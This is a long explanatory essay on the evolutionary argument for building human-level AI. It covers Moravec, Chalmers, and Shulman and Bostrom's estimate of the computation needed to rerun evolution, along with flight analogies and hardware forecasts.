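# The evolutionary argument for the computation needed to recreate intelligence

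## What the evolutionary argument is and where it came from

The evolutionary argument concerns whether people can build machines as intelligent as humans, and how much computation that would take. Natural selection produced the human mind without foresight or aim, so engineers, who can plan ahead and learn from their failures, should be able to produce similar intelligence. Forecasters add that selection worked on a finite number of animals over a finite time, so one can estimate how much computation a computer would need to repeat the process. The estimate serves as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to develop human-level artificial intelligence (AI), because at worst engineers would have to rerun evolution, and they will probably find a method that needs less.

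*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its most careful form. Carl Shulman was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in California, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. Shulman explained the idea of an upper bound most plainly in the slides for a talk he gave alone, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* He reasoned that if evolution can produce a feature, this puts an upper bound on the feature's difficulty, and that if intelligent search is much faster than evolution's blind search, the difficulty for engineers should be well below that bound. His examples of things hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilisation were fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. He allowed that the speedup may vary from problem to problem. It does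 vary, since engineers still cannot make a machine that grows and heals itself the way a mouse does, and nobody knows in advance whether intelligence is one of the problems engineers can solve much faster than evolution.

### Units and basic terms

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. The older spelling FLOPS looks like a plural but means the speed. The Japanese K computer, the world's fastest when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, so it could do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which has about 3 × 10^7 seconds.

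Estimates in this field range so widely that people compare them by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten. Two estimates that differ by three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand, count as close agreement. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to gain one order of magnitude in power. At that rate, computers would gain about fifteen orders of magnitude in a century.

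To repeat evolution on a computer, a programmer would use a genetic algorithm. The program holds a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a test called the fitness function. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, often mixing parts of two parents, and then scores the new generation. The total computation is roughly the number of candidates per generation, times the number of generations, times the computation per test. A thousand candidates over a thousand generations, with a test that takes 10^12 FLOP, would take 10^18 FLOP.

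The last of those three factors usually dominates. A program can hardly score a design for a mind by inspecting it, because the mind has to develop, learn and act before anyone can tell how intelligent it is. Each test may therefore involve simulating something like a brain for something like a lifetime. For this reason, most estimates of the computation evolution used are based on how much nervous activity occurred in the animals that selection acted on.

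Developers create today's leading AI systems by training them, not with genetic algorithms. A program feeds examples to a large neural network, measures the network's errors and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce them, many millions of times. A system's training computation is the total FLOP this process takes. It is the natural figure to compare with an estimate for evolution, because both measure the computation needed to find a capable system rather than to run one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is among the largest published estimates for a single model, but developers seldom disclose the number, and some newer models have probably used more. The K computer, at full speed, would have needed about 1,600 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4.

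### Moravec and the comparison with flight

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that the existence of intelligent animals should give engineers great confidence of matching them "in short order". Later writers often quote his comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and animal minds similarly show that matter can think.

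The other half of his comparison is about engines. Flight is very hard without a good ratio of power to weight, and he cited the steam-powered aircraft of the American inventor Samuel Langley. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and designers learn the fine points of aerodynamics best after they have some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. He thought AI researchers were in Langley's position. Their computers were too weak for the crude methods that would have worked, so they were trying to devise methods that needed little computation, with no evidence that such methods existed.

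To show how weak computers were, Moravec estimated the speed of human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a million-pixel image refreshed ten times a second. From the thickness of the visual cortex he inferred that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, or 10,000 image-wide operations a second. The PDP-10, the mainframe then used for much AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for each operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this figure to about 100,000, reasoning that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He believed that electronics could close the gap in a decade, and in a later version of the essay he suggested that machines might equal humans in the 1980s, which did not happen.

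Moravec also explained why blind search could succeed. If a designer looks for the best assembly of many parts by trying every combination, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of parts. A device with thirty parts and ten options for each has 10^30 combinations. If the designer instead settles the parts in ten groups of three, each group needs only a thousand trials and the whole job about ten thousand, plus some extra effort to fit the groups together. The designer will end up with a device, though probably one less efficient than the optimum. Moravec thought that biology and technology both proceed this way. Evolution built amino acids, then proteins, cells, organs and animals, and so got from lifeless matter to a technological civilisation in what he put at only two billion years.

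Moravec (1976) made a bolder claim in a revised essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he began in July 1976 and reworked in 1978. He held that we should not expect to find in nature any device that is too difficult for our technology to build, and that we could design whatever we do find there equally well without impossible difficulty. Taken literally this is wrong, because bacteria exist in nature and no laboratory in 1978 could assemble one from raw chemicals. The claim is more plausible if he meant later technology, but then it assumes what a sceptic doubts. The aeroplane is only one case of engineers catching up with nature, so it cannot establish a general rule. The revised essay's forecast, however, is more cautious, replacing the first version's "in short order" with a time span like that of other technological achievements.

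The first essay soon drew a sceptical reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which survives in the computer files of Stanford's AI laboratory. It is unsigned, but the initials JMC in its file name suggest that the writer was John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research. The writer shared Moravec's general optimism and granted that the shortest path to AI might include a millionfold increase in processing power. But he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, and he thought that existing computers could already reach it if programmed well enough. He added that most of the two billion years of evolution had apparently gone into the lower forms of life, perhaps even into the stage before sexual reproduction. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*,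 Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy's position as the orthodoxy of the time, which held that the machines were sufficient and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

### Counting evolution's effort

Moravec's factor of a million compared the speed of a computer with that of a brain. He did not use it to estimate how much computation it took to find the brain's design. Eric Baum, a computer scientist, took up that question in his book *What is Thought?* (2004). According to Shulman and Bostrom, Baum estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth.

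Baum set out to show that evolution could not have found its designs by brute force, and simple arithmetic supports him. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of only 67 letters has more than 10^40 possible sequences. Even if every creature that ever lived had carried a different version of that stretch, life would not have tried them all, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Selection must have exploited some structure in the problem, in which small improvements lead to larger ones, much as in Moravec's picture of assembly by stages. Baum also held that the organisation of the genome is itself one of evolution's valuable discoveries, because it makes useful variations easier to find.

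The number of creatures is a crude measure of the computation needed. A bacterium and a chimpanzee each count as one, although simulating the chimpanzee's life would take vastly more computation. Most of the creatures in Baum's total were microbes with no nervous system, and it is debatable whether an engineer would need to repeat their part of evolution.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, conceded in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that computers were nowhere near able to simulate evolution at full scale, but he thought engineers could leave most of it out. First, nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so most of life's history went into cells and simple bodies, which a programmer can replace with a ready-made virtual body. Second, natural selection rewards organisms for leaving descendants, and intelligence helps with that in some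 niches but is a disadvantage in others. A programmer can instead write a fitness function that rewards intelligence directly. Both points are hard to deny, but Shulman and Bostrom, who adopted them, found no good basis for even a rough estimate of how much computation they save.

### From Chalmers to the forecasts

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its shortest form in *The Singularity* (2010). The paper examines the idea that machines more intelligent than humans would design still better machines, setting off a rapid climb in machine intelligence. That idea needs a first premise, that human-level AI will arrive at all, and the evolutionary argument is one way to support it. The version that Shulman and Bostrom quote has two steps: evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles, and if evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level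 AI before long.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, and Chalmers's phrase "before long" is looser than it sounds, since he stipulated that it means within centuries. He guessed that the odds of human-level AI before 2100 were somewhat better than even, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before about 2040. He added the condition that nothing prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build it.

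Chalmers was also closer to McCarthy than to Moravec in considering software the main bottleneck. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from faster hardware. This is a serious objection to predicting when AI will arrive from computer speed alone, but an estimate of evolution's computation partly answers it. Evolution found the algorithms without a theory of intelligence, by trying variants and keeping what worked. A programmer with enough computing power to repeat that search would not need to know the algorithms in advance, because the search would find them. The dispute is then about how many FLOP the search requires and whether anyone could ever perform that many.

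In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom separated two claims that earlier writers had treated as one. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem can be solved by some manageable method, and the second is that engineers could solve it by running evolution again on computers. They estimated the computation the second would require and concluded that a straightforward rerun would remain infeasible even after another century of Moore's law, the long-term steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They also raised a difficulty that Moravec and Chalmers had not addressed. Any intelligent species that looks back at its own past will find that intelligence evolved there, however unlikely that was, so our existence alone does not show that evolution regularly produces minds.

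Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. In chapter 2, which surveys paths that might lead to machines more capable than people, he uses it as a reason to think that human-level AI is feasible, but still concludes that simply repeating evolution would take too much computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated evolution's computation at about 10^41 FLOP and used it as the "evolution anchor" in a forecasting report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts that report among the models shaping expectations about AI in research, industry and government.

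## Two versions of the argument and their premises

Evolution's success proves that variation and selection can produce human intelligence, but it leaves open whether engineers would have to use the same method or would find it the easiest. Shulman and Bostrom therefore set out two formal arguments. The argument from problem difficulty does not specify the engineers' method, while the argument from evolutionary algorithms has them rerun the evolutionary search. Both arguments concern AI that matches or exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking people care about, so a program that only beats grandmasters at chess does not qualify.

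The argument from problem difficulty has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
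5. Therefore engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms starts from the same two premises and then turns to computers:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to do as much optimization, within a human timescale, as natural selection did on the way to us.
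4. Therefore genetic algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom considered it well established that evolution produced us, and they were willing to grant that engineers soon solve problems that are not extremely difficult. Three claims remain in dispute. Both arguments depend on the claim that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The argument from problem difficulty also depends on a link between what evolution can do and what engineers can do, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on a forecast about computers.

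Only the forecast about computers requires a figure for evolution's computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution was infeasible, so they turned to the argument from problem difficulty, whose premises they thought people might find easier to support intuitively. Intuitions are much harder to check than a numerical estimate, though.

### What "non-hard" means

Shulman and Bostrom explained what they meant by "hard" with two extreme possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence and they are easy to find. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with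 life produces human-level intelligence.

The observable universe has perhaps 10^24 stars. If each had a planet with life, and each of those planets had a 1 in 10^1000 chance of producing a civilisation, the chance that even one would do so would be about 1 in 10^976. Under Hard Intelligence, we would exist only because the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see and has enough planets for a civilisation to arise somewhere.

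Most of the possibilities lie between these extremes, and Shulman and Bostrom did not specify where non-hard ends. The computation needed to rerun evolution rises steadily as success becomes rarer. If one living planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, a programmer should expect to simulate about a million planetary histories before one succeeds, which adds six orders of magnitude to the computation. Hard Intelligence adds a thousand orders of magnitude. No plausible improvement in computers could make up for that, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails if its second premise is badly wrong.

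"Non-hard" describes how reliably evolution produces intelligence, not how much search it needs. Evolution might reach human-level intelligence on nearly every planet with life and still need billions of years and an astronomical number of animals each time. Repeating that search on computers could therefore take far more computation than anyone could supply.

A planet can also fail to produce intelligence for reasons that do not matter to an engineer. Suppose that life almost never gets past single cells, but that once animals have simple nervous systems, human-level intelligence nearly always follows. Intelligence would then be very rare among planets with life, and the second premise would be false, but this would not hinder a programmer who started the search with simulated nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom made a similar point about geology and meteor strikes, which may have been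 unusually favorable to our ancestors but probably do not correspond to any serious problem in designing AI. The two arguments need only the narrower premise that the steps engineers would have to repeat were non-hard.

### From evolution to engineers

Even if evolution produced intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers might still be unable to recreate it. They have foresight and theory, which evolution lacks, but evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years.

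Shulman and Bostrom suggested that someone might cross this gap out of optimism, either about human problem-solving in general or about the ability of AI researchers to invent clever new methods. They did not try to settle whether such optimism is justified, but they argued that it needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument, and they warned against a *petitio principii*, or assuming what one is trying to prove. For example, a sceptic might ask why evolution's success in creating intelligence should carry over to engineers. An optimist who answers that AI researchers are obviously good enough to work out intelligence has assumed what the sceptic doubts. The general record of engineering would be a better answer because it is independent evidence, but that record would then need examining.

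Shulman and Bostrom noted that too much optimism about AI researchers creates a different problem. If we expect researchers to find brilliant enough tricks, we should expect them to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. It would then make no difference to the argument whether intelligence was hard to evolve, so the evolutionary premise would be unnecessary.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that engineers can run a search of 10^30 FLOP and that a blind search on one planet takes 10^40. If intelligence is non-hard, engineers succeed as long as their methods are at least 10^10 times as efficient as evolution's. They need to be 10^16 times as efficient if only one planet in a million succeeds, and 10^1010 times as efficient under Hard Intelligence. Someone who thinks engineers are only a million times as efficient as evolution will expect them to fail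 in all three cases. Someone who thinks they are 10^20 times as efficient will expect them to fail only under Hard Intelligence. The evolutionary premise therefore changes the prediction for anyone whose estimate of the engineers' advantage is between 10^10 and 10^1010 if the alternative is Hard Intelligence, but only between 10^10 and 10^16 if the alternative is one planet in a million.

This calculation simplifies engineering by treating it as a faster kind of search, when a good theory can make most of the search unnecessary. Still, it shows that the argument from problem difficulty depends on computation, even though that argument contains no figure for it. Anyone who accepts the argument assumes that the engineers' advantage is large enough to make up for the gap between a planet's resources and their own.

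### What birds show about aircraft

Flight is the usual example used to support the step from what evolution has done to what engineers can do, and Moravec relied on it. It is a useful test because people argued from birds to aircraft long before anyone knew who was right.

JF Ptak Science Books (2021), a bookseller's blog, reproduces an 1848 argument for flying machines. Its writer observed that a condor weighs millions of times as much as a mosquito and flies with ease, and asked why a still larger machine should not do the same. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, also from the nineteenth century, considered birds too, but concluded that human flight was "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" until someone discovered a material as strong, stiff and light as a goose quill.

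The American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave a more exact reason for doubt in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He agreed that a model of a bird would fly if it had the bird's weight and moved its wings in the same way, but he saw a problem with making it larger. If a designer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eight times but its wing area only four times, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb thought that animals confirmed this, because flying animals get no larger than the condor, which weighs much less than a man and was said to fly with difficulty after a large meal. He concluded that a machine that could carry a man would require some new metal or some new force, and that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

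The Wright brothers flew about two years later, without a new metal or a new force. Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but a larger machine can make up for having less wing area for its weight by flying faster, because lift grows with the square of speed. By 1903 petrol engines were light and powerful enough to provide that speed. Some years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* mentioned Newcomb's verdict in reporting a journey he had thought impossible.

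The 1848 writer and Newcomb drew opposite conclusions from the condor. The condor shows that a heavy body can fly, so no law of nature forbids it. The absence of larger flying birds is much weaker evidence, because birds are powered by muscle and also have to feed and breed. In general, evolution's achievements are good evidence of what is possible, but its failures are poor evidence that something is impossible. Newcomb compared flight with old mathematical problems such as trisecting an angle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving that the classical methods could never work. Anyone arguing about AI has the advantage that intelligence cannot turn out to be impossible in this way, because human brains already have it.

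Birds had been in plain view for all of human history, so their existence didn't indicate when people would fly. According to Discover magazine's timeline of flight, George Cayley published the first serious work on aeronautical engineering in 1809, and the Wrights made their first powered flight 94 years later. In between, designers learned some aerodynamics and engines improved. Someone who inferred in 1809 that flight would come "before long" would have been right only on a generous reading of the phrase. Newcomb also reasonably objected to the argument that because we have seen many wonders, nothing is impossible, especially when people have long sought a particular wonder and never found it. A list of famous inventions leaves out the projects that failed, so it is weak evidence that the next project will succeed.

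Flight has evolved separately at least four times, in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, according to Discover, so we can be fairly sure that it is non-hard for evolution. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. The flight example therefore supports the step from evolution to engineers, but it does not show that intelligence was non-hard for evolution.

How well engineers have matched birds is also debatable. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared aircraft with two flying animals. In weight times distance per unit of energy, the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, was about fifty times as efficient as the wandering albatross, while a Boeing 747 was less than a third as efficient as the albatross. In distance alone per unit of energy, the monarch butterfly was about 200 times as efficient as the Zephyr. AI Impacts called this weak evidence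 because the sample was small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized purely for either measure.

Aircraft succeeded because people wanted transport, which doesn't require everything a bird can do, such as perching on a branch. Human-level AI, as Shulman and Bostrom define it, has to match people at nearly all mental tasks. The history of flight is therefore good evidence that engineers can produce a useful form of a natural ability, but weaker evidence that they can reproduce all of it.

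### What would refute each argument

Both arguments fail if the steps that engineers need to repeat took extraordinary luck. Otherwise they have different weak points.

The argument from problem difficulty would be wrong if blind search on a planetary scale could reliably find intelligence, but engineers could not work out how to build it and lacked the resources to search for it. This would be hard to establish. Repeated failure to build it would be some evidence, but Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries, and on that reading even several decades of failure would prove little. If engineers build human-level AI by training neural networks, the argument's conclusion will be true, but that will not show that evolution was a good reason to expect it, because engineers might have found the same method even if intelligence had evolved only through extreme luck.

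The argument from evolutionary algorithms is easier to refute because it depends on how much computation the search needs. If the search needs far more than will ever be available, the argument fails, and Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the requirement could be reduced enough. The argument could also fail on a fast enough computer, because its conclusion follows only if the same amount of optimization produces comparable results in a computer and in nature, and a badly designed search could waste any amount of computation. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers had confused natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution.

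Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, wanted researchers to invest more in evolutionary methods, but his account of their record shows how the argument could fail in this way. Human designers usually did better than evolutionary methods at improving machine-learning systems, and he suggested that this might be because of poor choices in how the methods encode, score and breed candidates. He also thought the methods might lack some other ingredient, perhaps one that keeps pushing a population towards greater complexity. If so, a faster computer would not be enough. He admitted that he was generalising from a sample of one, since only nature has produced human-like intelligence.

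The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky responded to Chalmers's paper by suggesting that evolution might depend on more complexity than anyone could reproduce in time. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers defended artificial evolution, arguing that engineers need only a process that resembles the history of life in the relevant ways and produces an intelligent system, possibly by a very different route. This makes the project more feasible, but the more the engineers' process differs from natural evolution, the less we can infer from evolution's computation about how much they will need.

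Chalmers also took seriously the possibility that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He preferred to rely on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Emulation has its own difficulties, but copying a brain does not depend on whether evolution was lucky to produce it.

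## How Shulman and Bostrom estimated evolution's computation

The argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if computers will soon be able to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom tested this premise with a rough calculation. They assumed that intelligence was non-hard, so that simulating one planet would be enough. They then estimated how many nerve cells the world's animals have at any one time and how much computation it takes to simulate each cell. They concluded that simulating a billion years of this nerve activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, but the lower end does not follow from the numbers they gave.

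### Why they counted neurons

The simplest way to estimate evolution's computation is to count organisms, as Baum had done. About 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells live on Earth today, compared with about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. If engineers can leave out life before nervous systems, as Legg had argued, the number of organisms to count falls by more than eleven orders of magnitude, to roughly the number of insects.

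Scoring each insect takes a lot of computation because a program has to simulate its brain. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons. With a very simple model that takes 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating one fly for a month would take about 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP. Each second, the K computer could simulate a month of life for nearly forty flies. At that rate, it would need about eight billion years to do the same for 10^19 flies.

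Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons. A honeybee has just under a million, an ant about 250,000, and many smaller insects probably only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects had 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to account for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods, which are tiny marine crustaceans, and got 10^25. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

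These inputs are weak. The insect count comes from a 1952 publication, and Shulman and Bostrom cited no count for the copepods and other animals behind the extra factor of ten. They also assumed that today's population had existed for a billion years, although insects have existed for less than half that time. Correcting the time span would lower the result by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation each neuron needs.

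### What it takes to simulate a neuron

The figures for the computation needed to simulate a neuron come from research on brain emulation, the approach that Chalmers preferred. Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had collected them in a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

A neuron adds up signals from other neurons and sends out a brief electrical pulse when the total is high enough. Of the models of a pulsing neuron in the 2008 report, integrate-and-fire models need the least computation and reproduce little more than that rule. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952, also calculates the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane that produces the pulse. At the time, calculating a single pulse took eight hours with a hand-cranked calculator.

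According to the 2008 report, an integrate-and-fire model takes 5 operations per millisecond of simulated time, or 5,000 FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom kept the second figure and put "extremely simple" models at about 1,000 FLOP/s, slightly below anything in the report's comparison. All these models treat a neuron as a single point. A real neuron is a branching tree with thousands of connections, called synapses, to other neurons. A more detailed model simulates many small segments of the tree separately, which adds three or four orders of magnitude. A simulation can also treat a whole group of neurons as one unit, which Shulman and Bostrom thought could reduce the computation for the simple models by two or three orders of magnitude. The computation per neuron therefore ranges from about 1 FLOP/s to about 10^10 FLOP/s.

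The upper end is realistic if neurons must be simulated in detail. In what was then the largest simulation of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, researchers used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to model 22 million neurons, each divided into six segments, with 11 billion synapses. The machine had a capacity of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is about 3 × 10^9 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second, roughly 2,500 times the basic Hodgkin-Huxley figure. Most of this computation was for the synapses.

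But evolution's results may not depend on that much detail. In 2003 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published a model that needs only 13 operations to simulate a neuron for one millisecond, about a hundredth of what Hodgkin-Huxley needs. In his own comparison, it reproduced 21 typical features of how neurons behave, while Hodgkin-Huxley reproduced 19. His model imitates the pattern of a neuron's pulses and ignores the physics that produces them. If the pattern is all that matters for intelligence, nearly all of the computation in the detailed models is unnecessary.

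### Putting the numbers together

To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than real time. Simulating 10^25 neurons at that rate takes 10^34 times the computing speed needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The table gives the required speed for each type of model, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The last column gives the total computation, which is the speed multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

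| How the program models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed required (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many segments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

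The most detailed models, in the last row, require up to 10^44 FLOP/s, which matches the upper end of Shulman and Bostrom's stated range. The least demanding models, in the first row, require at least 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than the lower end, 10^31. To get 10^31 from 10^25 neurons, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes, which is far less than their least demanding model requires.

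They did not show this step, so any explanation of the difference is a guess. They may have used a smaller population for the low end. If a typical insect has only a thousand neurons, the world has 10^22 insect neurons, and at 1 FLOP/s each the required speed is exactly 10^31 FLOP/s. However, they wrote that the whole range was for 10^25 neurons, so the difference may be a mistake.

The total computation is more useful than the speed, because the speed depends on an arbitrary choice of one year. A computer that took ten years could do the same computation at a tenth of the speed. Shulman and Bostrom stated a range of about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, but their inputs imply a lower end of about 3 × 10^41. This corrected lower end is close to the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra later reached by a different method, and about fifteen orders of magnitude more than Epoch AI's estimate for training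 Grok 4.

### A century of Moore's law

Shulman and Bostrom's claim that another century of Moore's law would not close the gap only just holds for the range they stated. They expected a century to add about fifteen orders of magnitude, which would take the K computer from 10^16 to 10^31 FLOP/s, the bottom of that range. They also allowed a few more orders of magnitude for buying more hardware, using specialised chips or running the program for longer, and with those additions a century would be enough for the lower end they stated. Correcting the lower end to 10^34 makes their conclusion safer, so the mistake made their case look weaker than it was.

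The rate of progress is more questionable. Their figure of 6.7 years per order of magnitude describes commodity computers, but the K computer was a supercomputer. In the 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated 6.4 years per order of magnitude for commodity computers, 3.9 years for supercomputer power and 3.7 years for supercomputer power per dollar. Over a century, computers would gain nearly 26 orders of magnitude at the 3.9-year rate, instead of 15 at the 6.7-year rate. The next table shows how long progress would have to continue at each rate before a successor to the K computer could do the computation in a year.

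| Speed required (FLOP/s) | Years at 6.7 per order of magnitude | Years at 3.9 per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 (stated lower end) | 101 | 59 |
| 10^34 (corrected lower end) | 121 | 70 |
| 10^37 (very simple neurons) | 141 | 82 |
| 10^40 (Hodgkin-Huxley neurons) | 161 | 94 |
| 10^44 (upper end) | 188 | 109 |

At the faster rate, a century would be enough for everything except the most detailed models. The claim that a century falls short therefore depends on the slower rate, which Sandberg and Bostrom had described as more cautious. Neither rate is a safe guide to a hundred years, since both extend a trend observed for only a few decades. But even at the faster rate, the case needing the least computation would become feasible about seventy years after 2012, which is hard to call "before long" except in Chalmers's sense of within centuries.

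Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computation a cleverer search could save, and that it might have to save as many as thirty orders of magnitude. That is roughly the gap between the K computer and the upper end of their range, 28 orders of magnitude. The gap to the corrected lower end is 18.

Some readers have mistaken Shulman and Bostrom's premise for their conclusion. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quoted their sentence about computers soon being fast enough as an example of the optimism that has driven research on evolutionary methods. Shulman and Bostrom had written it as a premise to examine, and they could not find an estimate to support it. Yampolskiy's conclusion is close to theirs. He found that no genetic algorithm had written a non-trivial program from scratch without human help, and he blamed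 the computation this would take. In one project he criticised, the algorithm took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and about six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". The second message is eight or nine times as long but took about a thousand times as many generations. This is weak evidence about evolution, because scoring a line of text takes almost no computation and a better search method might have found both programs quickly.

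### How Bostrom restated the estimate

Bostrom included the calculation in *Superintelligence* (2014), largely in the same words. He kept the 10^25 neurons, the computation per neuron, the rate of 6.7 years per order of magnitude and the range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, so the doubtful lower end reached far more readers than the paper had. He replaced the K computer with China's Tianhe-2, the fastest machine in September 2013, at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which narrowed the gap by only half an order of magnitude. He also corrected a small error in the paper, which claimed that insects dominate the biomass on land, where plants outweigh them. The book claims only that they dominate the animal biomass.

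Bostrom changed the order of the argument more than he changed the numbers. In the paper, the argument from problem difficulty comes after the estimate, as a fallback. In the book, Bostrom discusses Moravec's version of that argument before the estimate, and weakens it. He lists things that engineers still do far worse than nature, such as self-repair and immune defence, and concludes that evolution sets at best an upper bound on the difficulty of designing intelligence, and that this bound could be far above what engineers can manage.

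Bostrom found the result "disappointingly indeterminate". The gap between Tianhe-2 and the 10^37 FLOP/s required for very simple neurons is about 20 orders of magnitude, and he thought a better-designed search might save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. If it saves twenty-five, engineers could have rerun evolution in 2013. If it saves five, they would have to wait about another century at the rate of progress he assumed. He concluded that without further work, we can learn little from evolutionary arguments about how hard human-level AI is to build or when it will arrive. In their paper, Shulman and Bostrom were more positive, writing that the evolutionary record should still increase our confidence that human-level AI is feasible. The two conclusions are compatible, because evidence can make us more confident that something is possible without helping us much to predict when it will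 happen.

### What $500 billion would buy

People determined to rerun evolution could use many supercomputers rather than one. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, made this estimate in a comment on KatjaGrace's (2014) post *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book. He suggested that a program that succeeded in repeating evolution would be worth at least $500 billion, and that this sum would pay for something like 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, which together would supply about 10^20 FLOP/s.

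Christiano remembered Bostrom's range as 10^30 to 10^40, so he put the gap at 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. He expected 35 years of hardware progress to reduce it to between 5 and 15 if the current rate continued, which he doubted. With the book's actual range, the gap in 2014 was 11 to 24 orders, or 14 to 24 with the corrected lower end. On his hardware assumptions, the corrected gap would still be 9 to 19 orders in 2049. His budget works out at $50 million per machine, which was low for a supercomputer of that class, but if each machine cost ten times as much, the gap would widen by only one order. Spending on this scale provides about four orders of magnitude more computation than a single supercomputer, equivalent to about 27 years of progress at Shulman and Bostrom's rate.

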